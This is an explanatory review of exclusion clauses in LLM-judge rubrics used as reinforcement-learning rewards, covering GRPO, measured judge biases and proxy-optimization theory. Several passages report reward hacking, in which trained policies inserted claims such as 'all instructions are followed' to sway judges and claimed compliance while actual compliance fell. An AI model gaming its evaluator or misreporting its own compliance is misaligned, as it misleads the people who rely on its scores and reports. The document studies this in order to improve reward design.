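# Exclusion clauses in LLM judge rubrics and what training does to the qualities they exclude

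## How a rubric's exclusions enter the training reward

An LLM judge is a language model (for images, a vision-language model) that developers prompt to score another model's output. Its rubric is the written criteria and instructions for scoring. Developers now often use those scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, mainly for tasks where no program can check the output, such as answering open medical questions, writing long factual essays or generating pictures. Many rubrics contain an exclusion clause, an instruction to ignore a named quality of the output, such as style, length or grammar. When the score is used as a reward, the clause affects not only the score but also which differences between outputs can change the model being trained.

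Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, trained a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 10,000 factual questions with known answers. String matching cannot recognise every correct phrasing, so they had GPT-4o compare each response with the reference answer, using the grading prompt from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. GPT-4o marked each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Correct responses earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0.

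According to the prompt, "Only semantic meaning matters", so the judge should ignore capitalization, punctuation, grammar and word order. The judge should also accept misspelt names, as well as hedged answers that contain the whole right answer and nothing that contradicts it. For a question about Barack Obama's children, the examples of correct answers include "sasha and malia obama" and a reply that most people would say Malia and Sasha, but that the speaker is unsure and would have to double check. These rules are sensible for marking a quiz, but when the grade is used as a training reward, a clear sentence and a garbled one earn the same reward if both give the right answer.

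### The training loop

The model under training is the policy. The usual algorithm for training it on a judge's scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Mao and colleagues ran as a baseline beside a variant of their own. One step goes like this. The trainer draws a prompt, and the policy samples a group of G outputs for it. The judge reads each output and gives a verdict, which a few lines of code turn into a reward r_i. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

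A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

A_i is the advantage of output i. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses groups of eight responses. If three of the eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The three correct answers get the same advantage even if one is a clean sentence, another is a lower-case fragment, and the third hedges so much that the name is hard to find. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal, however much the answers differ as writing. The paper tracks the share of groups in which every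 response receives the same reward.

GRPO normally also includes a KL penalty, which keeps the policy's distribution over outputs close to that of the starting model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, write the standard objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the price of moving away from it. The exact solution is

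π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep the relative probability they had in the starting model. Real training only approximates this solution, but it suggests that the penalty can favour whatever grammar the starting model had, good or bad, in a case like SimpleQA. Mao and colleagues have one rule outside the judge, which takes half a point from a response that breaks the required layout of one block of reasoning followed by one summary. That rule doesn't cover grammar or hedging.

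### From many criteria to one number

A single verdict is the simplest case. For open-ended tasks a rubric usually lists several criteria with weights, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. The reward is the weighted fraction that the output satisfies:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a question asks for a diagnosis. Naming the right diagnosis and recognising an emergency carry high weights, and mentioning the typical treatment carries a low one. With weights of 3, 3 and 1, a response that meets only the two heavy criteria earns 6/7, or about 0.86. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also allows negative weights for faults, so a response scores higher if it avoids them.

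If no criterion concerns readability, it appears in neither sum. But s_k comes from a judge that has read the whole response, and its verdict on the diagnosis may depend a little on how well the response reads. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this by splitting the judge's score into three parts:

J = r_true + B + ε

The term r_true is the quality that people want, B represents the judge's biases (such as favoring long answers or answers that include claims about their own quality), and ε is noise. The score J is thus a proxy reward that stands in for r_true. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while moving away from what people wanted; in this model, training increases B.

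An exclusion clause is meant to remove one piece of B by instruction, but many excluded qualities also belong to r_true. For example, grammar is no evidence about whether a date is right, so a judge of correctness should ignore it, but the person reading the answer would still like good grammar. A clause that works perfectly therefore removes this legitimate preference along with the bias.

### Three ways for a quality to go unscored

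A quality has no weight in the weighted formula if the rubric tells the judge to disregard it, if the rubric never mentions it, or if the judge never receives the information needed to assess it. The three cases differ in how the quality can still affect the verdict.

Some rubrics exclude a quality by telling the judge to ignore it, as SimpleQA's does. *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026), which trains a multimodal model to search, gets its reward from a judge with a similar prompt. The prompt tells the judge to ignore casing, punctuation, articles and spacing, and to "Ignore minor spelling errors if the core meaning is unambiguous". *CanvasAgent* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that creates and edits pictures by calling tools. One judge in its reward scores only how the final image looks, with the instruction "Ignore whether the requested content was correct; judge aesthetics only."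 This judge also receives the user's request, so following the instruction means disregarding information it has been given.

The aesthetic and correctness prompts in *CanvasAgent* also overlap more than the clause suggests. The aesthetic prompt rules out high scores for images with misspelt text, which is at least partly a matter of content, and the correctness prompt lists "overall visual fidelity" among the things to look at.

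*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses the reverse exclusion, leaving out visual finish. Its judge scores images from 1 to 5 "based solely on semantic alignment between the image and the prompt", and only the word "solely" excludes other qualities. The judge prompt is used for evaluation, not as a training reward.

A rubric can also exclude a quality by not mentioning it. A prompt reproduced in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) is used to score programs from 0 to 5 on "whether the generated code correctly implements the functionality" that the user described. It does not mention style, speed or security. The outcome-grading prompt in *TruthRL* (2025) goes through the ways a prediction can match the true answer and has no step for tone or readability. *RubricArmor* (2026)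 explains that when a rubric used in training lacks an essential criterion, a response can violate that requirement "without losing reward". In one of its examples, the rubric checks only whether a response names the right capital, so a response that does so but contains a factual error elsewhere gets full marks. When a rubric omits a quality, the judge has no instruction to set aside its own preferences, so that quality may or may not affect the score.

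The strictest way to exclude a quality is to withhold it from the judge. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), a judge chooses between two Python programs based on test outcomes, and the judge's prompt includes the sentence "You cannot see either solution." The code's readability cannot affect the verdict unless it is reflected in the test outcomes. Similarly, when Mao and colleagues evaluated reasoning models on SimpleQA, they gave the judge only the summary that follows the reasoning, so the judge could not see whether the reasoning was rambling or tidy.

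Some designs are borderline cases of exclusion. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge scores both the correctness of a solution and the coherence of its reasoning, but the policy's reward includes only the correctness score and some rewards for format. For the policy, this amounts to omitting coherence from the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early statement of the rubric method, describes its "Optional" criteria as "Nice-to-have style or extra depth". These criteria have a low weight but are not excluded, so a policy can still gain a little reward from better style.

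### Why designers write exclusion clauses

Rubrics exclude certain qualities mainly because judges tend to give too much credit for length, formatting and a confident tone. *RubricBench* (2026) attributes the move towards rubrics partly to policies that learned to exploit verbosity and superficial tone in earlier reward models without getting better. Rubrics alone do not solve the problem. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) examined a policy trained by GRPO on the scores of a rubric-based judge. The policy gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, but only 2.5 points once the scoring controlled for style. On 541 instruction-following prompts, 56 of its responses explicitly claimed to comply, compared with 1 for the starting model, while its actual compliance fell.

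Adding a line to a rubric takes less work than training a better judge. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that its policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to sway the judge. Fine-tuning the judge helped, and the paper reports that the problem was fully solved in its experiments after every rubric gained two criteria asking the judge to look for such tricks. These criteria penalise the behaviour, whereas an exclusion clause would only ignore it, but both are easy to add. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) has a judge principle closer to an exclusion, under which a response with a factual error loses to one without, "regardless of style or length". In its example, the two-word answer "cocoa beans" beats a long essay on chocolate that wrongly adds coconut oil. This principle ranks accuracy above style, so style can still matter between two accurate answers.

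The clauses in the SimpleQA and *Glance-or-Gaze* prompts have a different purpose, which is to stop the judge from failing correct answers over details such as a missing capital letter. Without them, the policy might be penalized for a correct answer.

Designers also use exclusions to assign different qualities to different rewards. *WeLM-Image* (2026), for example, trains an image generator with separate reward models for prompt alignment, aesthetics, text rendering and naturalness. If one judge also scores a quality assigned to another, that quality counts twice. Zhu and colleagues give this reason in their aesthetic prompt, where they note that correctness "is evaluated elsewhere". Their reward gives correctness a weight of 0.3, aesthetics 0.1, a judge of tool use 0.2 and rule-based checks 0.4.

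Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, show how much depends on the rest of the reward. They trained a Llama model to write long answers with fewer false claims, using

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [the judge prefers the answer to a reference answer]

F is the number of claims that a search-based checker finds supported, T is the number of all claims, and the bracket is worth 1 or 0. The judge's prompt tells the judge not to try to verify facts and adds, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Facts still dominate the reward through the first term, but length has no direct support in the main model's reward, because Chen and colleagues removed the term for detail by setting λ to zero.

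A separate reward term for an excluded quality may also be too weak to make up for the exclusion. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that the relevance term in a factuality reward contributes so little that true but off-topic claims earn as much as relevant ones.

Zhang and colleagues offer the most general defence of restricting what a judge may consider. They built rubrics by comparing responses from stronger models, and wanted the reward to capture the substance of those responses without their surface habits. They argue that rubrics suit this purpose because they are "insensitive to irrelevant aspects of the responses by design". They also call the restriction a double-edged sword, since a rubric that ignores so much can score an excellent response the same as a merely great one. Their defence holds for aspects that really are irrelevant, but grammar, readability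 and visual finish are irrelevant only to particular criteria and still matter to the people who use the output.

### What can happen to the excluded quality

When a model trains on scores from a judge told to disregard a quality, that quality may fall, so that the trained model writes worse sentences or draws uglier pictures than the model it started from. The quality may also drift, changing little or in no consistent direction. Or it may rise, for instance because outputs that score well on the named criteria also tend to be better in other respects.

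Training curves cannot show which of these has occurred. In the SimpleQA case, Mao and colleagues report that plain GRPO raised accuracy from 18.9 to 23.6 percent, but accuracy would be the same whether the model's grammar had improved or worsened. Grammar has to be measured separately, often by a held-out judge, which developers use only for evaluation and never for reward. The held-out judge also needs different instructions, because a second judge with the same exclusion clause would ignore the excluded quality just as the first is supposed to. Mahmoud and colleagues found, in a case of omission, that strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the starting model.

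## Whether judges disregard what they are told to disregard

If a judge told to ignore style still takes off points for slang, style has an unintended weight in the reward. Residual sensitivity is the effect that an excluded quality still has on the judge's score. Researchers can measure it by testing the judge alone, before any policy trains on its scores.

### Measuring residual sensitivity

The usual test works with pairs. A researcher takes an answer x and makes a second version x′ that differs only in the excluded quality, for instance by adding spelling mistakes. The judge scores both under the same rubric, and the researcher averages the difference over many pairs:

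Δ = mean of [s(x) − s(x′)]

Here, s is the judge's score. A judge that follows the clause has a Δ of zero, apart from noise. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias similarly, as a systematic change in score under an edit that preserves an answer's factual content and logical structure. If the judge picks a winner instead of giving scores, the equivalent measure is how much more often it picks one version than the other.

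Measuring the clause's effect requires two values of Δ, one with the clause in the rubric and one with it deleted, from the same judge scoring the same pairs. The effect is Δ without the clause minus Δ with it. Most of the available studies ran only one of these two conditions.

The criterion determines which edits should affect the score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change of register, which should affect a verdict on tone but not a verdict on whether a claim fits its evidence. Adding an exclusion clause therefore means that some edits that would otherwise have mattered should no longer affect the score.

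They also point out that a low Δ can come from a bad judge. A judge that gives every answer a 7 is insensitive to style only because it is insensitive to everything. So they also measure how often the verdict changes after a small edit that alters what is being judged. Their seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. At settings where 94.5 percent of verdicts stayed the same after an irrelevant edit, only 31.9 percent changed after a relevant one.

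Bias can also be confused with plain error. A judge that prefers a wrong answer in bold type may be swayed by the formatting, or it may be unable to solve the problem. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, to separate the two. For each of 12 biases, including length, formatting, confident tone and citations, they sampled 500 human-labelled pairs of answers and injected the irrelevant feature. They then used a strong model to filter out pairs in which the injection had changed which answer was better. They measured bias only on pairs that the judge got right before the injection, so mistakes it already made don't count as bias. They tested 18 judges and still found substantial biases, which differed from judge to judge.

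Asking the judge to explain its score does not replace a paired test. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant cues, such as age or educational status, to the material under judgment. On a creative-writing benchmark, age cues strongly affected verdicts, but none of the six judges mentioned them in its explanations.

### Judges with instructions to ignore writing style

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) is the most direct test of an exclusion clause. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. This gave 180 altered answers, each paired with its original. An informal algebra answer, for example, begins "u gotta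 subtract 5 from both sides".

Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all 240 texts from 1 to 10. The prompt contained two exclusion clauses. One told the judge to take nothing off for style or for mistakes in grammar, spelling and punctuation, and the other gave the same protection to informal or "non-standard English". On essays, both judges penalized all three kinds of rewriting anyway, by these average amounts:

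| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 points | 1.20 points |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 points | 0.90 points |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 points | 0.30 points |

All six losses are statistically significant. For the largest, the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points, so Llama marked nearly every informal essay down by about two points. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 conditions reached significance, with Qwen deducting 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in maths. The losses in programming were close to zero.

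The maths result is weaker evidence than the programming result that the judges disregarded style as instructed. Both judges gave nearly full marks to most maths answers, and their scores had almost no correlation with the human marks, so a style penalty would have been hard to detect. In programming, the scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human marks, and style still had almost no effect.

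The study is small, with 20 questions per subject, and the team wrote the answers and assigned the human marks itself. Both judges date from 2024. A casual rewrite can also blur an essay's argument, which would be a fair reason to deduct points. The most important limitation here is that Jadhav and colleagues never ran the judges without the clauses. Their results show that a large penalty can remain despite an exclusion clause, but without the clause the penalty might have been twice as large or exactly the same.

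Other findings suggest that the difference between essays and checkable subjects is not clear-cut. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an LLM-based system for scoring students' written responses in an assessment where spelling is not supposed to count. Average scores barely moved until errors affected about 35 percent of the characters. Judges of open-ended writing can therefore ignore spelling, at least, when the scoring system suits the purpose. But judges of code can be swayed by appearance. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) replaced the variable names in Python programs with random strings. From two characters upwards, longer names made judges more favourable to both correct and incorrect programs. The rewrites by Jadhav and colleagues did not test for this.

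### Markdown against plain prose

Formatting has a larger effect than most other surface features when the rubric doesn't mention it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose. An unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers markdown minus the share in which it prefers prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown always wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

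Markdown can make a text easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. To see whether human readers share the preference, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time. Two people are too few for a precise figure, but the gap between them and most of the judges is wide.

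Soumik's baseline prompt asks for a verdict with reasoning and contains no exclusion clause. This is therefore a case of omission, and the scores measure sensitivity to style without a clause. Of the methods the study compared for reducing this sensitivity, chain-of-thought prompting worked best. It makes the judge analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict, and it lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. Showing the answers in both orders hardly affected style bias. A combined method, with step-by-step analysis, a five-part rubric and both orders, left Gemini Pro at 0.74 and raised Claude to 0.73. It still improved Claude's agreement with human preferences on a general benchmark from 58 to 69.5 percent, so a judge can become more accurate overall without becoming less sensitive to style.

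Soumik recommends that evaluators either convert all answers to the same format or tell the judge to disregard formatting. The second option is an exclusion clause, and the study doesn't test it.

### Naming the bias, and having the judge check itself

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, come closer to testing judges with and without an exclusion clause. They compared a standard prompt with one that warns the judge about a particular bias. In a third condition, the judge gave a verdict under the standard prompt, critiqued that verdict for signs of the bias, and then decided again. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B.

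In each of their test pairs, the wrong answer has a feature that might sway the judge, and the right answer lacks it. For authority bias, the wrong answer cites invented studies and the right one cites nothing. For formatting bias, the wrong answer to a maths problem has typeset equations and step headings, and the right one is plain text. There are 500 pairs for each bias, and the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the right answer.

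| Judge | Bias | Standard prompt | Bias named | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Authority | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Authority | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Formatting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Formatting | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

A warning that named the bias helped with invented citations. It fixed 62 of the 106 authority pairs that Claude initially got wrong, while self-critique fixed only 28. In its critiques, Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

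The warning did not help with formatting, which is much closer to what exclusion clauses usually cover. All three judges got slightly worse, but only by two to four verdicts out of 500, which could be chance. The warning also made little difference on length, where accuracy changed by about one point in either direction. Self-critique helped all three judges on both tests, and raised Gemma's accuracy on the length test from 76.4 to 91.6 percent. Across all seven biases in the study, it improved 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. Self-critique therefore seems more promising than a warning for style and length, though it requires extra calls to the judge. Yin and colleagues caution that they built the new tests from questions with clear answers, so the benefit might not carry over to creative writing or open conversation.

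An instruction to disregard something can also make a judge discard useful evidence along with misleading evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examined judges that act as agents and sometimes see an earlier reviewer's verdict in their input, and added one line telling the judge not to defer to any such verdict. Cases in which the earlier verdict turned a right decision into a wrong one fell from 18 to 5 percent, but cases in which it corrected a mistake also fell, from 30 to 12 percent. A clause excluding style could have the same effect wherever clear writing is a sign of clear reasoning.

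### Whether verdicts follow the rubric at all

An exclusion clause is one sentence in a longer rubric, so it can't do much if the rubric has little effect on the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how much effect a rubric has, using 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors. They had a language model reverse one criterion for each conversation and left the answer unchanged. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict every time. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 16.8 percent of cases when a Gemma model had written the answers and in 32.2 percent when a Llama model had.

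These numbers concern only one small judge. In a companion test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it. The judge's verdict flipped in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs, so it had trouble with the whole task and did not simply overlook the rubric. Some failures may also come from badly made pairs, because a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed criteria and answers, though the team checked them by hand.

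They also trained a classifier that predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance from the criterion's text alone, which they read as a sign that a criterion's wording influences the verdict regardless of the answer. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) cites the same result to support a more favourable view, that demanding criteria produce more failures, as they should. In its own comparison, the content of the rubric affected a judge's strictness more than the choice of judge model did. This is encouraging for rubrics in general, but a rubric can set how strict a judge is without controlling which qualities the judge responds to.

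Evidence on that narrower point is mixed. Encouragingly, two judges in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) kept four criteria for summaries about as separate as human experts did, and far more separate than crowd workers did. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for a halo effect, in which a high mark for one trait of an essay pulls up the marks for others. Its 12 judges showed some halo, but none more than the more halo-prone of two trained human raters on the same essays, so some halo is normal for human graders too.

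Other tests show judges relying on habits that the rubric should override. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a scoring scale but kept the description of each level, so that a low number meant a good answer. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the new scores, converted back to the original scale, agreed with the first set no better than a repeat run did, and no judge was fully immune to the change. *VisionQ* (2026) asked vision-language judges which of several images best met a stated visual criterion. Deleting the criterion barely changed their accuracy. Perhaps the judges were choosing whichever image looked best overall, although the criterion may also have been easy to guess from the images. The study gave its human raters an exclusion clause, which told them to judge the criterion and "not which image looks most attractive overall".

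*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly judges respond to a single added sentence. In the study, one model fills in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A second model, the checker, reads the checklist but not the image, and decides whether the checklist supports a sentence from the radiologist's report. The checklist often leaves a finding out, so the checker may have to judge the sentence "No pleural effusion" when the checklist doesn't mention fluid around the lungs. Without guidance, eight checkers differed greatly in how they handled such sentences. When the sentence agreed with the label taken from the report, Gemma-3-4B accepted it in 1 percent of cases and Phi-4-mini in 97 percent.

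The team then told five of the checkers that any finding missing from the checklist was absent. This instruction covers how to read omissions and is not an exclusion clause, but it allows the same kind of paired test. A checker that follows it should treat a checklist with gaps the same as one with every absence written out. Vosoughi and colleagues measured how much the rate of false alarms (wrongly rejected sentences) rose after the checklist model was trained, using each version of the checklist. For Qwen3-VL-8B, writing out the absences made this rise 5.3 percentage points smaller under the normal instructions and 1.6 points smaller with the added instruction, so the checker partly followed it. A larger Qwen model responded to the instruction on only one of two patient groups. MedGemma, OLMo-2 and Phi-4-mini showed no detectable response on either.

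Editing the checklist was more reliable than explaining it. When the checklist stated every absence, all the checkers except Gemma-3-4B accepted 97 to 100 percent of the sentences reporting those absences, though they also accepted most of the negative sentences that contradicted the label. This favours stripping the markdown before the judge sees the answer, because that doesn't rely on the judge following an instruction to ignore formatting.

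### When judges obey the clause

An exclusion clause is most likely to work when the named criterion can settle the verdict by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 chose a plain correct answer over a well-formatted wrong one in 97.6 percent of pairs, even with no warning, because the arithmetic settled the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, strongly preferred markdown in Soumik's pairs, where the content was identical and only the formatting differed. The two results are compatible even if both models have the same preference for markdown. A clause should therefore be much more likely to work in the SimpleQA prompt, which has a reference answer to compare against, than in a request to rate an essay's argument "regardless of style".

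The strength of the judge matters too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to answers and measured the effect on eight judges. The bias score was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. More accurate judges were also less affected by the order of the answers, but even the better ones changed 12 to 15 percent of their verdicts when the order was reversed. These results all come from one dataset.

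In 2026 tests, some features influenced frontier judges more than others. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for length bias, and all scored below 0.011, which is practically nothing. The paper warns that it used a single rubric and one measure of length. In image editing, *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) added irrelevant cues to the material that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored from 1 to 10. A bandwagon cue, which suggests that other people approve, raised their scores for following the editing instruction by 0.24 to 0.45 points. Naming a model as the source changed those scores by at most 0.13 points. Neither study compares scores with and without an exclusion clause, so the effect of a clause on how frontier judges score open-ended work remains unmeasured.

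Averages over all pairs can also hide the cases where an excluded quality has the most influence. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when human annotators had called a tie but the judge named a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. Near-ties are likely within a GRPO group because the answers tend to be similar, and a policy in training can exploit whatever preference the judge uses to break them.

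## Why an unscored quality falls, drifts or rises

If a judge obeys its exclusion clause perfectly, so that residual sensitivity is zero, the excluded quality has no direct effect on the reward. It makes no difference to the policy whether the rubric excludes the quality, the rubric omits it, or the judge never sees it. Training can still change the quality through its connections with what the judge scores. One body of theory assumes that qualities compete for a limited resource and predicts that the excluded quality will fall. Another result, which follows from the KL penalty, allows it to rise, fall or stay the same.

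### Competition for a shared resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world but gives an optimizer a goal that mentions only J of them. A state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The person's true utility rises with every attribute. The proxy utility rises with each mentioned attribute and doesn't depend on the others.

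Each attribute k has a lower bound b_k, and every state s must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. This constraint works like a budget, so lowering one attribute leaves room to raise another.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the optimization settles at a state s*, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. To prove this, suppose some unmentioned attribute k is still above its lower bound b_k. Lowering it by a small amount ε leaves the proxy unchanged but creates slack in the budget. Because C is continuous, that slack is enough to raise some mentioned attribute by a small amount δ. This raises the proxy, so s* was not the best state.

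Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four must add up to no more than 100. Suppose none can go below zero. The best state then gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the optimizer raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to about 14.1.

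The theorem describes where the unmentioned attributes end up, and people may still be better off overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, x and y, whose sum is the true utility. Feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither feature can go below zero, and the proxy counts only x. From any starting point, optimization ends at x ≈ 4.25 with y at its minimum of 0. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started at (2, 2).

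Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that true utility can fall below any chosen level. The proof assumes that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, and that moving far in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. Neth objects that the second assumption excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth proposes assuming instead that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. These assumptions seem reasonable for readability in a medical answer, since few people would accept an unreadable answer to gain a few more correct facts.

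Theorem 1, applied literally to a rubric that scores correctness and excludes readability, predicts correct answers in the worst prose the policy can produce. But two of its assumptions may not hold for such a rubric. One is that better prose always uses up resources that could have made the answer more correct. This may be true of a long medical answer with a token limit, where sentences that explain a term leave less space for further facts, but capitalizing somebody's name doesn't take up any of that space.

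The theorem also assumes that the proxy always has room to rise. A SimpleQA-style reward has a maximum of 1, so once the answer is right, resources saved by writing badly can't raise it further. A rubric with many criteria comes closer to meeting this assumption, since the policy can often use the saved space to satisfy another criterion.

If readability doesn't trade off against correctness, the policy can reach its highest correctness at any level of readability. The highest achievable reward is then the same at every level, so the theorem doesn't imply that readability will fall.

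Scoring every quality does not remove the problem either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the model to proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but weight those attributes wrongly. In their example, an agent running a restaurant values both meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. Whether a bad weighting does this much damage depends on which combinations of attributes are achievable. A rubric that gives readability a very low weight could therefore produce nearly the same result as one that excludes it.

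### Paying for one task out of two

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to stop teaching creative thinking and oral and written communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

In the model, a teacher chooses effort t₁ on basic skills, which the school can measure, and t₂ on higher-order thinking, which it can't. The personal cost of the two efforts is C(t₁, t₂). The teacher does some of the second task without any pay for it, much as a language model writes grammatical sentences before anyone rewards it for grammar. From the model's conditions for the teacher's best choice, it follows that

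dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂/C₂₂

where C₂₂ is positive and C₁₂ measures how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and paying for test scores draws effort away from higher-order thinking. If it is negative, they are complements, and paying for the measured task increases the unmeasured one as well. The economic theory therefore allows for a rise.

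For most of the paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that tasks are substitutes, meaning that the worker has a fixed amount of attention and can move it freely between them. The best contract can then be a fixed wage with no bonus, which they prove for a building contractor whose unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is essential to the value of the job.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this approach to AI training. An output has N qualities, of which the evaluation covers only K. The policy divides a budget B of effort among them, and effort e_i produces quality g_i(e_i), with diminishing returns. People give quality i a true weight w_i, and the reward gives each scored quality a weight r_i. The policy behaves as if it were maximizing the sum of all the qualities with these effective weights:

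- scored quality: λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i
- unscored quality: (1 − λ)w_i

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward drives behaviour, as opposed to the model's existing tendency to do what people want. Proposition 1 compares the resulting division of effort with the ideal one, which uses the true weights. An unscored quality never gets more effort than in the ideal division, and it gets less if both divisions give it some.

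The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight, which Wang and Huang call the distortion index, D_i. It equals 1 − λ for every unscored quality and is higher for every scored one. At the best division of effort, the last unit of effort must bring the same weighted return for every quality. If the quality with the lowest index got more effort than in the ideal, all the others would also need more than their ideal levels to keep the returns equal, and the total would exceed the budget.

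In a simple example, one quality is scored and the other is not, g(e) = √e for both, the budget is 1, and r and both true weights equal 1. The scored quality then has an effective weight of 1, and the unscored quality has an effective weight of 1 − λ. Because marginal returns are equal across the two qualities, the effort spent on each is proportional to the square of its effective weight.

| λ | Effort on scored quality | Effort on unscored quality | Level of unscored quality | Sum of both qualities |
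|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideal) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

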